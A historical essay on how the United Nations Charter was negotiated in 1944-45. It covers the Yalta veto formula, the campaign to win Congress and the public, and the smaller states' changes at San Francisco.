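The Americans argued that requiring unanimity on enforcement protected the great powers, and that giving other countries a hearing would make the organization acceptable. In the Office of the Historian's *Voting Procedure* (1945), a memorandum prepared for Stettinius, American officials doubted that the Latin American countries and the British Dominions would join without such a hearing.

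The next day Molotov accepted the proposal without further comment. According to *Bohlen Minutes* (Bohlen, 1945), the record kept by one of Roosevelt's advisers, he explained that Stettinius's report and Churchill's remarks had convinced his government that the formula fully guaranteed the unity of the great powers. In the same speech he asked for seats for the republics. He did not make his acceptance conditional on them, but Roosevelt and Churchill had just thanked him for a great step forward and must have found the request harder to refuse.

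### Was it wise to put off the vote?

On 21 September Roosevelt and Hull agreed to end the round of talks with the Soviets and publish what the delegates had settled. The text appeared on 9 October, but its section on Council voting contained only a note that the question was "still under consideration". Newspapers such as The Oregon Statesman (1944) printed the proposals in full.

The four powers published the proposals before they had agreed on voting, which gave other governments and the public more than six months to study the text before the San Francisco conference. In 1919 outsiders had only about ten weeks between the publication of the draft Covenant and the adoption of the final text. American officials used part of the six months to go through the proposals chapter by chapter with Latin American ambassadors, and reached the last chapter on 9 February. If the four powers had waited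 to publish until they agreed on voting, nobody else would have seen the text before the middle of February.

But people were debating a text that lacked its most contentious rule, the voting formula. Robert Summers, who compiled a volume of articles on the proposals for The Reference Shelf in April 1945, complained that most criticism concerned what the proposals left out, and that too little was known to support a proper argument. The formula became public only after Yalta, when the great powers had already committed themselves to it.

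The delay also pushed back the conference of all the Allies. In September Stettinius had hoped to hold it in December (Dominion's *TO BE MADE PUBLIC SOON* (1944)), but it opened more than four months later. The issue went to three leaders who were also dealing with Poland, Germany and the last months of the war, and who had to decide on the Soviet seats at the same meeting. One of them had hardly read the proposals.

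Officials probably could not have avoided the deferral to Yalta, because Gromyko had no authority to give way and Stalin had already refused Roosevelt in writing. The deferral also left the leaders less to do than the word implies, since officials had written the compromise and London had accepted it before they met. At Yalta, Stalin gave his consent, which more drafting in Washington would not have obtained.

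### Did national interests empty the planners' design?

Hilderbrand (1990) argues in *Dumbarton Oaks* that by the summer of 1944 the four powers cared more about protecting their sovereignty than about preventing another world war. In his view, they turned away from a strong organization and created one that only looked like a powerful peacekeeper.

Hull's plan of December 1943 was stricter than what the great powers later agreed. Under the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, the Council could only recommend ways of settling a dispute unless it found a threat to peace, and legal disputes would "normally", rather than always, go to the court. The Yalta agreement also let a great power veto any action against itself, while Hull's plan had barred it from voting.

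By July 1944, before the great powers met, the State Department had already dropped its proposed ban on countries voting in their own disputes and left the question open, though its delegates went on to argue for the ban. The Soviet Union sometimes wanted a stronger organization than the United States did. It asked for air forces that could act without waiting for each government's approval, and Stettinius hesitated because of Congress. The request carried little risk for Moscow if it had a veto over how the Council used those forces.

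Hilderbrand is right that the organization could not have restrained a great power, but a stricter rule might not have changed this. If the Council had voted for force against the Soviet Union or the United States, the other members would have had to fight the kind of war they were trying to prevent. Churchill told Stalin that disputes between the great powers would remain a matter for diplomacy.

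The limits of the veto were more open to negotiation. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) disputes the impression given by many histories of the United Nations that the veto could not have turned out differently. The record of these months supports that argument on peaceful settlement, since Stalin wanted parties to a dispute to have a veto and then gave up the demand. On enforcement, however, the Americans had written unanimity into their own plan in 1943, and by Yalta none of the three governments was asking for anything else.

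## How did the planners win Congress and the public before the war ended?

After Yalta, the new organization still needed the consent of the US Senate, which had rejected the League in 1919 and 1920. The State Department had been working on this problem since 1942.

### Members of Congress among the planners

The Department's Advisory Committee included senators and representatives from both parties, some of whom gave it little time. In the summer of 1943, Myron Taylor wrote to Roosevelt that the committee had put off its last meeting until September because the congressional members were "occupied" (*Mr. Myron C. Taylor to President Roosevelt*). Their membership was still useful, because a senator who had sat with the drafters could hardly complain later that the President had hidden the plan from him.

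Any treaty would go first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In his profile *The Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, Isaiah Berlin, who reported on American politics for the British embassy, listed 23 members and described only eight of the Democrats as all-out supporters of the administration. Hiram Johnson of California, a leading opponent of the Versailles treaty, still sat on the committee.

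### The declarations of 1943

In September 1943 Republican leaders met on Mackinac Island, Michigan, to agree on a postwar policy. Vandenberg led the group that wrote the foreign policy statement, which had to suit both isolationists and supporters of a strong world body. Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a resolution by J. William Fulbright, a first-term Democrat from Arkansas, and in November the Senate passed one by Connally.

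| Statement | What it favored | Safeguard | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackinac declaration, 7 September | "Responsible participation" in a postwar organization | The members remain sovereign nations | None in Congress |
| Fulbright Resolution, 21 September | "Appropriate international machinery" with enough power to keep the peace | The United States takes part "through its constitutional processes" | 360 to 29 |
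| Connally Resolution, 5 November | An "international authority with power to prevent aggression" | The same, plus a reminder that treaties need two thirds of the Senate | 85 to 5 |

According to TIME's *Postwar Catalyst*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a 50-word version of Fulbright's text in June. The version that the House passed in September added the phrase about constitutional processes. Frederick Smith, an Ohio Republican, still objected that treaties were none of the House's business and that the wording could only mean an international police force. He voted no, along with 25 other Republicans and three Democrats. Dominion's *U.S.A. and World Peace* (1943) cites a New York newspaper's claim that many isolationists voted yes reluctantly because public opinion left them no choice.

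The Senate moved more slowly. By September, Time complained, Connally's committee had spent 28 weeks on a batch of postwar resolutions. The best known came from two Republicans, Joseph Ball and Harold Burton, and two Democrats, Carl Hatch and Lister Hill, who wanted the Allies to start building during the war an organization with its own military force. Papers Past's *Senate Sidesteps Committing U.S.A. In Post-War Affairs* reported that the committee set Fulbright's text aside to write its own, and that some members wanted to wait for the Moscow conference. The debate began on 25 October. After the Moscow Declaration of 30 October, the committee added the declaration's phrase "general international organization" to the draft.

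Several senators said they were promising little. David Walsh of Massachusetts, a Democrat who had opposed the Versailles treaty, called the resolution "an offer – not a commitment". Carl Hayden of Arizona said that it bound no senator to vote for any treaty. William Langer, a North Dakota Republican who voted against it, compared its sponsors to salesmen who got a farmer drunk behind his barn and told him that the fine print on a contract for a threshing machine meant nothing. Fascinating Politics' *The Fulbright and Connally Resolutions* (2026), which quotes these speeches from the Congressional Record, lists the other opponents as Johnson, Henrik Shipstead, Burton Wheeler and Robert Reynolds. Robert La Follette Jr. paired against it, meaning that he and a supporter both refrained from voting. Counting Langer, four of these six men sat on the Foreign Relations Committee.

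The 85 votes are weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted on a treaty. In 1919, too, most senators had favored joining the League in some form but could not agree on which form. The resolutions were more useful as authority that the planners could cite. When Hull sent Roosevelt his plan for the organization in December 1943, he described it as carrying out the Atlantic Charter, the Moscow Declaration and the congressional resolutions.

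### Hull and the eight senators

In the spring of 1944 Hull asked Connally to gather a small group of senators so he could show them the draft. The eight senators were the Democrats Connally, Alben Barkley, Walter George and Guy Gillette, the Republicans Vandenberg, Austin and Wallace White, and La Follette, a Progressive. Vandenberg wrote in his diary that the plan was surprisingly conservative, because it gave the United States a veto over the use of force.

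Hull did not get the written endorsement he wanted from the group of senators, mainly because Vandenberg would not commit himself to defending a peace settlement whose terms he did not know. Hull went ahead without it at the end of May. *Organisation For Security* (Press, 1944), a New Zealand newspaper editorial, overstated the senators' support by assuming that they had agreed unanimously on the broad plan.

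These talks delayed the negotiations with the Allies. Campbell (1973), in *Masquerade Peace*, describes how Stettinius, in London that April, proposed starting formal talks in late May. Hull told him to hold back, because commitments to the British might make members of Congress think the Department was trying to force its program on them. Churchill suggested June, but Stettinius could not give him a date. The Dumbarton Oaks talks did not open until late August.

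### Keeping the subject out of the 1944 election

That August Thomas Dewey, the governor of New York and Republican candidate for President, warned against a "cynical peace" in which four powers would dominate the earth by force (Papers Past's *Before War Ends*). Hull denied that the government planned any such peace and offered to confer with Dewey if party politics stayed out of it. Hull feared that the plans for peace could collapse if they became the subject of a domestic quarrel, according to Dominion's *World Coercion* (1944).

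Dewey sent his foreign policy adviser, the lawyer John Foster Dulles, to meet Hull, and told Hull that the result should be "wholly bipartisan" (United Press' *Dewey adviser to meet Hull* (1944)). Dulles consulted Austin and Vandenberg on the morning of the first meeting. He told reporters that the subject was not entirely out of the campaign (AP's *Hull, Dulles meet today* (1944)). On 7 September, however, The Pittsburgh Press' *Dewey, Hull agree on ‘waging peace’* (1944) reported that Dewey had accepted the security plans as above party politics.

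Hull gave Dewey an advance copy of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals. Dulles replied that the organization should have more power, and suggested deleting the clause that kept it out of countries' domestic affairs. Republican senators had demanded such a protection in 1919. Hugh Wilson, a Republican diplomat, also followed the talks for his party, and only Hull and one of his assistants knew about it.

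Roosevelt broke the understanding. Ball, a Republican senator from Minnesota, refused to support Dewey unless Dewey made his position on the organization clear. Dewey hesitated over whether the American delegate could commit troops without asking Congress each time. In a speech in New York on 21 October, Roosevelt said Congress should give the delegate that authority in advance, just as a policeman who sees a burglar does not call a town meeting before making an arrest. Ball endorsed him within two days. Campbell concludes that the President violated the spirit of the agreement. Roosevelt also took a political risk, because polls showed the public about evenly divided on the question, and Hull had been courting Dulles partly to stop Vandenberg from raising it.

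Roosevelt won with 53.7 percent of the vote. Voters also defeated several isolationist senators, including Gerald Nye of North Dakota, a member of the Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright moved from the House to the Senate.

### Vandenberg's speech and the delegation

On 10 January 1945 Vandenberg told the Senate that no country could any longer make itself safe by acting alone. He criticized the privileges of the great powers but gave the Dumbarton Oaks plan measured support. He also proposed that the major Allies immediately sign a separate treaty to keep Germany and Japan disarmed. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Division of International Security and Organization* notes that this treaty would have let the President use force at once without going to Congress. Russia would then have had less reason to seek security by controlling its neighbors.

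Vandenberg's speech made public a change that had taken at least sixteen months. He had already led the drafting at Mackinac, voted for the Connally Resolution and spent the spring of 1944 going over Hull's draft. People at the time still treated the speech as a conversion, and Haynes and Ignatieff call him a "notorious" isolationist. The speech came at a good time for the administration, because quarrels over Greece and Poland had soured many Americans on their allies.

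Acheson, the Department's new Assistant Secretary for relations with Congress, quickly arranged for Vandenberg and other Republicans to meet the President. Later that month all the newly elected senators signed a letter promising to support the program. Roosevelt then chose Vandenberg and Connally for the delegation to San Francisco, whereas Wilson had taken no senators to Paris. He also chose Sol Bloom and Charles Eaton, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee; Harold Stassen, a former Republican governor of Minnesota; and Virginia Gildersleeve, the dean of Barnard College. Stettinius led the delegation, and Dulles came as an adviser.

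### The publicity campaign

On 1 October 1944, John Dickey, who ran the Department's public liaison work, wrote that once a finished treaty existed, the only useful question would be whether people were for or against it. The government therefore had to win them over while the text could still change, which left a few months. The Department had few staff for this, so he proposed working through private organizations.

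Stettinius met representatives of 95 organizations on 16 October, including unions, churches, farmers' groups, the American Legion and the Daughters of the American Revolution. Many already had a network. *The UN Association-USA* (Wurst, 2016) traces the most committed to the League of Nations Association, whose director, Clark Eichelberger, had met Roosevelt repeatedly since 1936 and aired ideas that the President wanted to test on the public. Eichelberger also served on one of the State Department's planning committees, so he was campaigning for a plan he had helped to write.

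Haynes and Ignatieff and van der Merwe and Hadshar give figures for the campaign:

- More than 1.25 million people received an eight-page pamphlet with the text of the proposals. The Department distributed about 2.2 million publications of all kinds.
- Officials held 335 meetings with leaders of private groups between October 1944 and June 1945. The Department approved about 500 speaking engagements in seven months, compared with 57 speeches in the first half of 1944.
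- *Watchtower Over Tomorrow*, a 15-minute film made with Hollywood, went to more than 16,000 theaters.
- By the Department's own estimate, its radio series reached 10 to 15 million listeners.
- The Woodrow Wilson Foundation mailed 318,000 free copies of the text and nearly went bankrupt. The Union for Democratic Action released a million copies of a cartoon brochure called *From the Garden of Eden to Dumbarton Oaks*.

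The partners also departed from the official line. Americans United for World Organization had been delighted by the October meeting but would call the proposals only "a first long step". In January the director of the World Peace Foundation told Stettinius that the Department was less open to criticism of the proposals than it claimed. Haynes and Ignatieff find no sign that officials asked groups to limit discussion after that.

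Senator Taft accused the State Department and the Treasury of "nation-wide propaganda" and suggested that they had broken a law against spending public money to influence Congress. Government lawyers disagreed, and Taft did not ask for an investigation.

### Did the campaign or the war change opinion?

The polls come from Campbell, van der Merwe and Hadshar, and Haynes and Ignatieff. The questions differ, so the percentages do not form a single trend.

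| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early October 1944, before publication | Should the United States join a postwar organization? | 90% yes |
| December 1944 | Have you heard of Dumbarton Oaks? | 43% yes |
| January 1945, after Roosevelt's annual message | Do you support the San Francisco conference? | 60% yes |
| February 1945 | Have you heard of Dumbarton Oaks? | 52% yes |
| After Yalta | Do you support the San Francisco conference? | 80% yes |
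| March 1945 | Have you heard of Dumbarton Oaks? | 60% yes |
| By the opening of the conference, April 1945 | Should the United States join an organization with police power? | 81% yes |

Nine in ten Americans already wanted to join before the campaign had distributed any pamphlets, and the House had passed the Fulbright Resolution a year earlier, so the campaign cannot have created this majority. Eichelberger and his colleagues at the League of Nations Association had spent the 1920s and 1930s making much the same case to a country that mostly ignored them, which suggests it was probably the war that changed people's minds. The largest rise in support for the conference followed Yalta, which would have been front-page news without any help from Dickey.

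Public knowledge of the plan rose by 17 points in three months, and the campaign probably helped, although newspapers deserve some of the credit. The campaign may also have kept support from falling further during the winter, when the news from Europe was bad, but nobody can measure that. Its speakers rarely went where the opposition was. More than two thirds of their appearances were in the Northeast and mid-Atlantic states, while Senators Langer, Shipstead and Wheeler came from North Dakota, Minnesota and Montana.

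Haynes and Ignatieff go further and claim that the Department's leadership and its partnerships were the "essential difference" between Roosevelt's success and Wilson's failure. They see no evidence that differences between the Covenant and the Charter explain the two results. But the Charter had no equivalent of the Covenant's Article 10, and Roosevelt's officials had shown leading senators the draft in advance. Either difference could have won the seven votes Wilson lacked in 1920.

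In the October poll, 71 percent said that a great power accused of aggression should not be able to block action against itself, but the Yalta formula gave it that right.

### The vote on the Charter

Truman delivered the Charter to the Senate on 2 July 1945. An Associated Press survey of 75 senators had already found 52 ready to approve it and none opposed, and the State Department was receiving 20,000 letters a week. The Senate approved it on 28 July by 89 votes to 2.

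Langer and Shipstead cast the two votes against. Of the other three senators who had voted against the Connally Resolution, Wheeler now voted yes, Reynolds had left the Senate, and Johnson was dying.

### Bankers, Taft and the Bretton Woods Act

The Treasury had more trouble with the Fund and the Bank. The American Bankers Association accepted the Bank but opposed the Fund, which in its view would lend to countries almost automatically, whether or not they could repay. Taft compared the Fund to pouring money down a rat hole. Supporters needed only a simple majority in each house, but they wanted Republican votes, and they got many of them by accepting conditions. Some came from the Committee for Economic Development, a group of businessmen who favored the agreements, and Jesse Wolcott, the senior Republican on the House banking committee, helped to negotiate the final version. The main conditions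 were:

- A council of senior officials, chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury, would coordinate American policy in both institutions.
- The President needed the approval of Congress to change the American quota, alter the gold value of the dollar, lend more to either institution or accept an amendment to its Articles.
- The American representatives had to ask the Fund to confirm that its money was for temporary help with current payments, and could not pay for relief, reconstruction or armaments.
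- They also had to ask the Bank to confirm that it could make long-term loans to stabilize currencies, which would leave less of that work to the Fund.

None of these conditions changed the Articles, so the Treasury did not have to reopen them with 43 other governments. As with Lodge's reservations of 1919, Congress attached its own terms to a text it could not rewrite, but this time the administration accepted them. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, the House in June and the Senate on 19 July. In 1946 the Fund's directors adopted the interpretation Congress wanted, which settled part of the quarrel between Keynes and White over how freely members could borrow.

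### What the senators got in return

The clearest concession to Congress concerned troops. The Charter kept the Dumbarton Oaks rule that each country must ratify its agreement to supply forces, and required it to do so through its "constitutional processes", the phrase that the House had added to Fulbright's resolution. During the debate in July, senators disagreed over whether such an agreement would need a treaty vote or a majority of both houses. To settle the matter, Truman sent a message from Potsdam the day before the vote, promising to submit the agreements to both houses (Congressional Record, 1945). Congress would therefore vote once, to approve the size and type of the forces, and would not have to vote again each time the Council called for them.

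The senators also wanted the veto, but it is harder to credit them with securing it. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think the veto was close to inevitable, since the Soviet Union would have demanded whatever power the United States had. Hull's drafters had put unanimity into their plan before he met the eight senators. They had evidently anticipated what the Senate would want, and Vandenberg was pleased to find it already in the plan.

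## What did the smaller states change at San Francisco?

When the conference opened on 25 April 1945, the smaller states had been able to study the Dumbarton Oaks proposals for six months but had never voted on them. At San Francisco each had one vote. They could not change the Security Council's voting rules, but they and allied private groups changed much of the rest of the proposals.

### How the conference voted

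Forty-six states accepted invitations, and the conference admitted four more: Argentina, Denmark, Ukraine and Byelorussia (called White Russia at Yalta). They proposed about 1,200 amendments, according to the British government's *A Commentary on the Charter of the United Nations*. Twelve technical committees went through the draft text in private, paragraph by paragraph, and passed their results to four commissions that met in public.

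Each amendment, and each paragraph of the sponsoring powers' own text, needed two thirds of the votes cast. If all fifty states voted, it took 34 votes to pass a paragraph and 17 to block it. The twenty Latin American republics could have blocked any amendment or paragraph by voting together. In 1919, the great powers had held a majority on the commission that wrote the League of Nations Covenant.

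The sponsoring powers limited the effect of this rule by changing their draft only when they all agreed. The U.S. State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor* records 12 meetings of the four and 29 more with France. They issued joint amendments on 4 May, and the committees started work on them three days later. After that, the five generally voted together. The Soviet delegates had to clear every compromise with Moscow.

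The method caused resentment. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that Nelson Rockefeller, the Assistant Secretary of State for Latin America, complained that the Americans could not tell friendly delegations which issues the five were discussing. The great powers could also ask for a second vote. When a technical committee dropped the clause on expelling members, the Executive Committee of fourteen states recommended that it reconsider. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, called such reversals power tactics, but the clause went back into the Charter.

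### The fight over the veto

Evatt led the smaller states' effort to limit the veto. Dee, in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, quotes the New York Times's verdict that he arrived as "a virtually unknown second-string delegate" and left as the most effective voice of the small powers. According to the Australian Department of External Affairs' *Department of External Affairs to Posts* (1945), he wanted to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, and from Charter amendments that the Assembly had twice approved by a two-thirds majority with three permanent members in favor. He did not ask the great powers to give up their veto on sanctions or force.

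Under the Yalta formula, a great power that was not a party to a dispute could veto even a recommendation to negotiate. Delegates could not tell whether such a power could also stop the Council from discussing the dispute. On 17 May Cadogan, for Britain, interpreted the formula to mean that it could not, but according to the newspaper report *San Francisco Talks*, the Russians, the Americans and some of his own delegation disagreed. A subcommittee then sent the sponsoring powers a questionnaire on how the formula would apply to particular decisions.

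#### The crisis among the five

Moscow's answer arrived on 1 June, and Gromyko told the other four great powers that the veto covered even the discussion of a dispute. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.–U.S.S.R. Conversations* records his argument that the Council's first step might start a chain of events ending in war, so the great powers had to agree on that step too. Stettinius replied that the United States could not sign such a Charter, and Vandenberg said it would never get through the Senate.

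Forde and Evatt (1945), in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, describe how Lord Halifax, now the senior British delegate, explained the deadlock to the Dominions on 3 June. He saw three courses:

- The conference could stop, which might mean no organization.
- It could amend the text to protect discussion, which might mean an organization without Russia.
- It could finish the Charter and even sign it, on condition that it would not come into force until the five had agreed on the veto.

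Halifax recommended the last of these to London. He also noted in the cable, with some satisfaction, that the Soviet reading matched exactly what Evatt had said the Yalta text meant.

Halifax thought that only an appeal to Stalin could change the Soviet position. Harry Hopkins, whom Truman had sent to Moscow, put the American case to Stalin, who gave way. The deadlock broke on 7 June, and Official News Service's *Sudden Break* called the suddenness "almost startling". Stettinius asked his colleagues to play down the Soviet defeat.

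#### The statement of 7 June

The four sponsoring powers answered the questionnaire with a joint statement, which France also accepted. The United Nations later reprinted it as an annex to its official study of Article 27, the Charter's voting rule. Its main points are:

- The Council's own arrangements, such as its rules, its president, its meetings, its subsidiary bodies and whom it invites, are procedural.
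- No single member can stop the Council from considering and discussing a dispute, or keep the parties from being heard.
- The great powers' unanimity is necessary from the moment the Council orders an investigation, calls on states to settle their differences or makes a recommendation.
- If members disagree on whether a matter is procedural, the decision on that question also needs the votes of all the permanent members.

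The last rule became known as the double veto. Suppose nine members want a subcommittee to hear witnesses about a coup. They call it a subsidiary body, which any seven members may set up, but the Soviet Union calls it an investigation, which a permanent member may veto. The Council first votes on whether the matter is procedural. The Soviet Union votes no, which makes the matter non-procedural, and then vetoes the subcommittee itself. The sponsoring powers thought important cases of this kind were unlikely to arise.

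Gromyko lost the argument for a veto on discussion, but in their statement the sponsoring powers adopted his reasoning for every stage after that. They justified the veto on investigations with the same chain of events he had described, starting it one step later.

#### The Australian amendment

Evatt was not satisfied and put his amendment to a vote, although he expected to lose. In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), he explained his reasons to Ben Chifley, Australia's acting Prime Minister, who was worried about a deadlock. Evatt thought most countries would yield under great pressure and hope for improvement later. He thought a vote would put Australia's objection on record and leave room to dispute the sponsoring powers' interpretation after ratification, without endangering the Charter.

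Large powers openly pressed the small states to accept the veto. *San Francisco Talks* reported in May that two of the five delegations were spreading word that Russia would not ratify if the small nations changed the veto. On 8 June Connally told his own delegation that he would warn the small powers that the United States considered the wording essential to its joining. In The Harvard Crimson's *Evatt Calls Veto Power Dangerous* (1947), Evatt recalled "plenty of hatchet-men around the committees", though he also praised the delegates' sense of responsibility. Several Latin American delegates later resented the suggestion that pressure had made them abstain on the voting article.

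The committee defeated the amendment in the early hours of 13 June, by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and five states absent. Evatt's cable from that morning, also titled *Evatt to Chifley*, lists New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba among the supporters. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had declared general support for his position.

Ten days later, in a press statement that survives as *Evatt to Makin* (1945), he claimed that the amendment would have passed if the great powers had not made clear they would not sign a Charter that included it. This is possible, but even if all 15 abstaining states had voted with him, he would have had only 25 of 45 votes, and he needed 30. At least five of his opponents would also have had to change sides, and those opponents presumably included the five great powers and the two Soviet republics.

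Any seventeen of the smaller states could also have blocked the Yalta formula by denying it the two-thirds majority it needed, but they did not. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* stresses that the veto's existence, scope and holders were all open to debate. By June, however, the choice was between this veto and no Charter.

### How self-defense got into the Charter

The Dumbarton Oaks proposals did not mention self-defense. They allowed regional organizations but barred them from using force without the Security Council's authorization, which any permanent member could veto. In March 1945 the American republics had agreed in the Act of Chapultepec to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all. The sponsoring powers had exempted treaties against the wartime enemies from needing authorization, which suited the Soviet Union and other European states. The Latin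 Americans wanted similar freedom.

On 8 May the heads of eight Latin American delegations asked Stettinius not to let a single power outside the Americas veto their common defense. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Third Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) show the Americans divided that afternoon:

- Secretary of War Stimson, by telephone, wanted the right to act in the hemisphere free of the veto, even if the Soviet Union did not immediately agree.
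- Rockefeller warned that if the United States was attacked, it would have to ask the Council's permission to respond, and one state could refuse.
- Dulles held that states kept a right of self-defense whatever the Charter contained. Vandenberg objected that this made every state a law unto itself.
- Pasvolsky feared that a regional alliance with the right to use force would bring intervention on a grand scale to a system built on non-intervention.

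The British did not like special exemptions either, and Eden told the foreign ministers that the request made him "very unhappy". The solution was a general right of self-defense instead of a regional exemption. Under Article 51, any member may defend itself against an armed attack, alone or with others, until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Members must immediately report their actions to the Council. Evatt claimed some of the credit, since Australia had proposed a right of self-defense if the Council failed to act.

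The Latin American republics succeeded where Evatt failed partly because they had twenty votes. They also had allies in Washington who wanted the same thing, and the Soviet Union lost nothing by accepting a right open to every country.

### The two texts compared

The table draws on the Dumbarton Oaks text that DFAT reproduces and on the Charter as the United Nations adopted it.

| Subject | Dumbarton Oaks proposals, October 1944 | Charter, June 1945 |
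|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | No mention | A right of individual and collective self-defense (Article 51) |
| Use of force | Members may not use force in ways inconsistent with the organization's purposes | The ban also names force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence" (Article 2) |
| General Assembly | May discuss peace and security, and study economic and social cooperation | May discuss anything within the scope of the Charter (Article 10) |
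| Economic and Social Council | Works under the Assembly and is not a principal organ | Still works under the Assembly, but is a principal organ (Article 7) and may draft treaties and call conferences (Article 62) |
| Economic aims | Solutions to economic and social problems | Full employment and higher living standards, which members pledge to pursue (Articles 55 and 56) |
| Human rights | One phrase, in the economic and social part | A purpose of the organization, a task of the Assembly, and a commission (Articles 1, 13 and 68) |
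| Colonies | No mention | Duties toward all colonies, and a trusteeship system (Articles 73 to 91) |
| Domestic affairs | Outside the rules on settling disputes | Outside all the organization's work except enforcement (Article 2) |
| Private organizations | No mention | The Economic and Social Council may consult them (Article 71) |
| Revision | Every permanent member must ratify an amendment | The same, plus a procedure for calling a review conference (Article 109) |

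Delegates did not settle the Assembly's right of discussion until 20 June, six days before the signing. *The San Francisco Conference* (1945) records the wording that Evatt and the five powers agreed on that day. The Assembly could now discuss almost any subject, including the work of the other organs, but it still could not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council was handling unless the Council asked.

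The smaller states sometimes limited what the organization could do. Australia pushed hard to keep it out of domestic affairs, and the resulting clause also gave governments an argument against criticism of how they treated their own citizens. The new words on territorial integrity also came from the smaller states. They resemble Article 10 of the League Covenant but omit its promise to defend other members.

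#### Colonies and trusteeship

Under trusteeship, a state governs a territory on behalf of its inhabitants and answers to an international body. The five powers negotiated the terms among themselves from 30 April to 18 June. Australia pressed for duties toward colonies that would never come under the system. The French objected that Dumbarton Oaks had left colonies out and Yalta had provided only for a trusteeship system, so the conference should not write principles for every dependent territory.

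Britain and France would not accept the word "independence" in the general declaration. Harold Ickes, the American Secretary of the Interior, urged the American delegation to support including it, while the Navy preferred the existing draft. The adopted declaration contains only a promise to develop self-government. The separate trusteeship chapter includes "self-government or independence" as a goal, according to the inhabitants' freely expressed wishes.

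Evatt counted seven Australian amendments among those adopted, including the duty to send the organization regular statistics on conditions in the colonies. He lost the dispute over who would sit on the supervisory body, the Trusteeship Council. The great powers wanted seats for all the permanent members of the Security Council. Australia and Egypt opposed this, and the committee sided with the great powers by 32 votes to 5.

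#### The review conference

After failing to remove the veto on amendments, the smaller states asked for an early chance to reconsider the Charter. The American delegation was ready to let two thirds of the Assembly call a conference, instead of the three quarters it had first wanted. Newspapers reported this, which weakened the delegation's bargaining position. Stassen opposed setting a date for the conference because the demand came from countries that thought the Charter inadequate.

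Under Article 109, two thirds of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council can call a conference to review the Charter. If none had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly with seven Council votes would be enough to approve it. No permanent member can veto the conference, but any of them can block the amendments it proposes by refusing to ratify them. Pasvolsky insisted that the United States could not join without control over amendments.

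This led to a quarrel over leaving the organization. Unlike a permanent member, a small state could be bound by an amendment it had voted against. The sponsoring powers had wanted no withdrawal clause, and a Belgian delegate drafted a compromise for the conference records. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) describe Vandenberg reading it aloud with such theatrical scorn that his colleagues applauded. Most of them now favored a plain right to withdraw, but Truman opposed one. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the committee recorded its view that members could leave in exceptional circumstances.

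### What the private organizations won

On 9 April Stettinius had invited 42 private organizations to send consultants to the American delegation. They included unions, churches, business groups, and Jewish and African American organizations. The State Department wanted their support in the coming Senate debate and had no clear idea what the consultants would do at the conference.

According to Gaer's *Making a Difference* (2020), Virginia Gildersleeve, an American delegate, told the consultants on 2 May, the last day for amendments, that the delegation would not ask for a commission on human rights. Joseph Proskauer of the American Jewish Committee and several others drafted an appeal, collected 21 signatures and met Stettinius at five o'clock. They asked that the Charter include human rights among the organization's purposes, its principles and the Assembly's tasks, and that it explicitly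 mention a human rights commission. Proskauer warned Stettinius that if the delegation did not fight for these requests, it would lose public support in America and never get the Charter ratified.

Half an hour later, Stettinius read the appeal to the American delegation and then telephoned Truman. Britain and the Soviet Union preferred that the Charter refer generally to whatever commissions might be necessary. Clement Attlee conceded for Britain, and the others followed. Article 68 therefore requires the Economic and Social Council to set up a commission for the promotion of human rights.

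Gaer, who worked for the American Jewish Committee, gives its representatives a large share of the credit, but her own evidence suggests a smaller one. Vandenberg pointed out at the meeting that two of the four requests were already on the delegation's list of 19 April. The phrase "without distinction as to race, language, religion or sex" came from the Soviet Union, whose proposal also included rights to work and to education. The Americans refused to name those two rights unless the text also named others, such as freedom of expression. The consultants' clearest gain was the commission, which the Americans had been about to give up.

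Private organizations also gained a permanent place in the system. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals had allowed only intergovernmental agencies to take part in the Economic and Social Council's discussions, without a vote. Article 71 of the Charter also allows the Council to consult non-governmental organizations. They have no seat, and the Council decides the arrangements, but the article went further than the League's Covenant.

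### How much was settled beforehand?

The University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* concludes that the smaller nations generally failed to limit the veto or give the Assembly more power. Evatt told the press that 26 of Australia's 38 amendments had succeeded, but he was describing his own work and counted proposals that other changes had made unnecessary. The two accounts also differ in scope, since the university's is mostly about power over security and many of Evatt's successes were in other areas.

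The great powers had already settled nearly everything on security, and the smaller states obtained only a few adjustments to the Security Council's composition and powers. Canada and others secured a vote for any country asked for troops in the Council's decisions on using them. The one large change was Article 51, which let states fight together without waiting for the Council. It passed because the United States wanted it too.

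The claim is wrong outside security, though not every change was a victory for small states. The five had chosen to concede some points. On 8 May Stassen told his colleagues that giving way to the smaller powers on several of them would produce a Charter fairly quickly. The sponsoring powers proposed some additions themselves, such as the references to justice and international law that China had requested at Dumbarton Oaks.

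Delegates at the conference had the most freedom where the planners had left gaps. For example, they added three chapters on colonies in two months. The great powers arrived with an agreed formula for voting in the Security Council, and the smaller states obtained an interpretation of it but no change to its wording.

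## What did the planners fail to foresee?

The planners mainly failed to foresee the atomic bomb, which was a secret from nearly everyone who drafted the Charter, and how quickly the European empires would break up. People had pointed out most of the other later problems while the planners were at work. The planners knew that the Security Council would work only if the great powers agreed, and they went ahead because they saw no alternative. They also knew that Britain would end the war short of dollars and allowed for it in 1944, but the terms of the 1945 American loan removed that protection.

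### The atomic bomb

Fifty states signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, and American scientists set off the first atomic explosion on 16 July. The Charter therefore has no provision for nuclear weapons.

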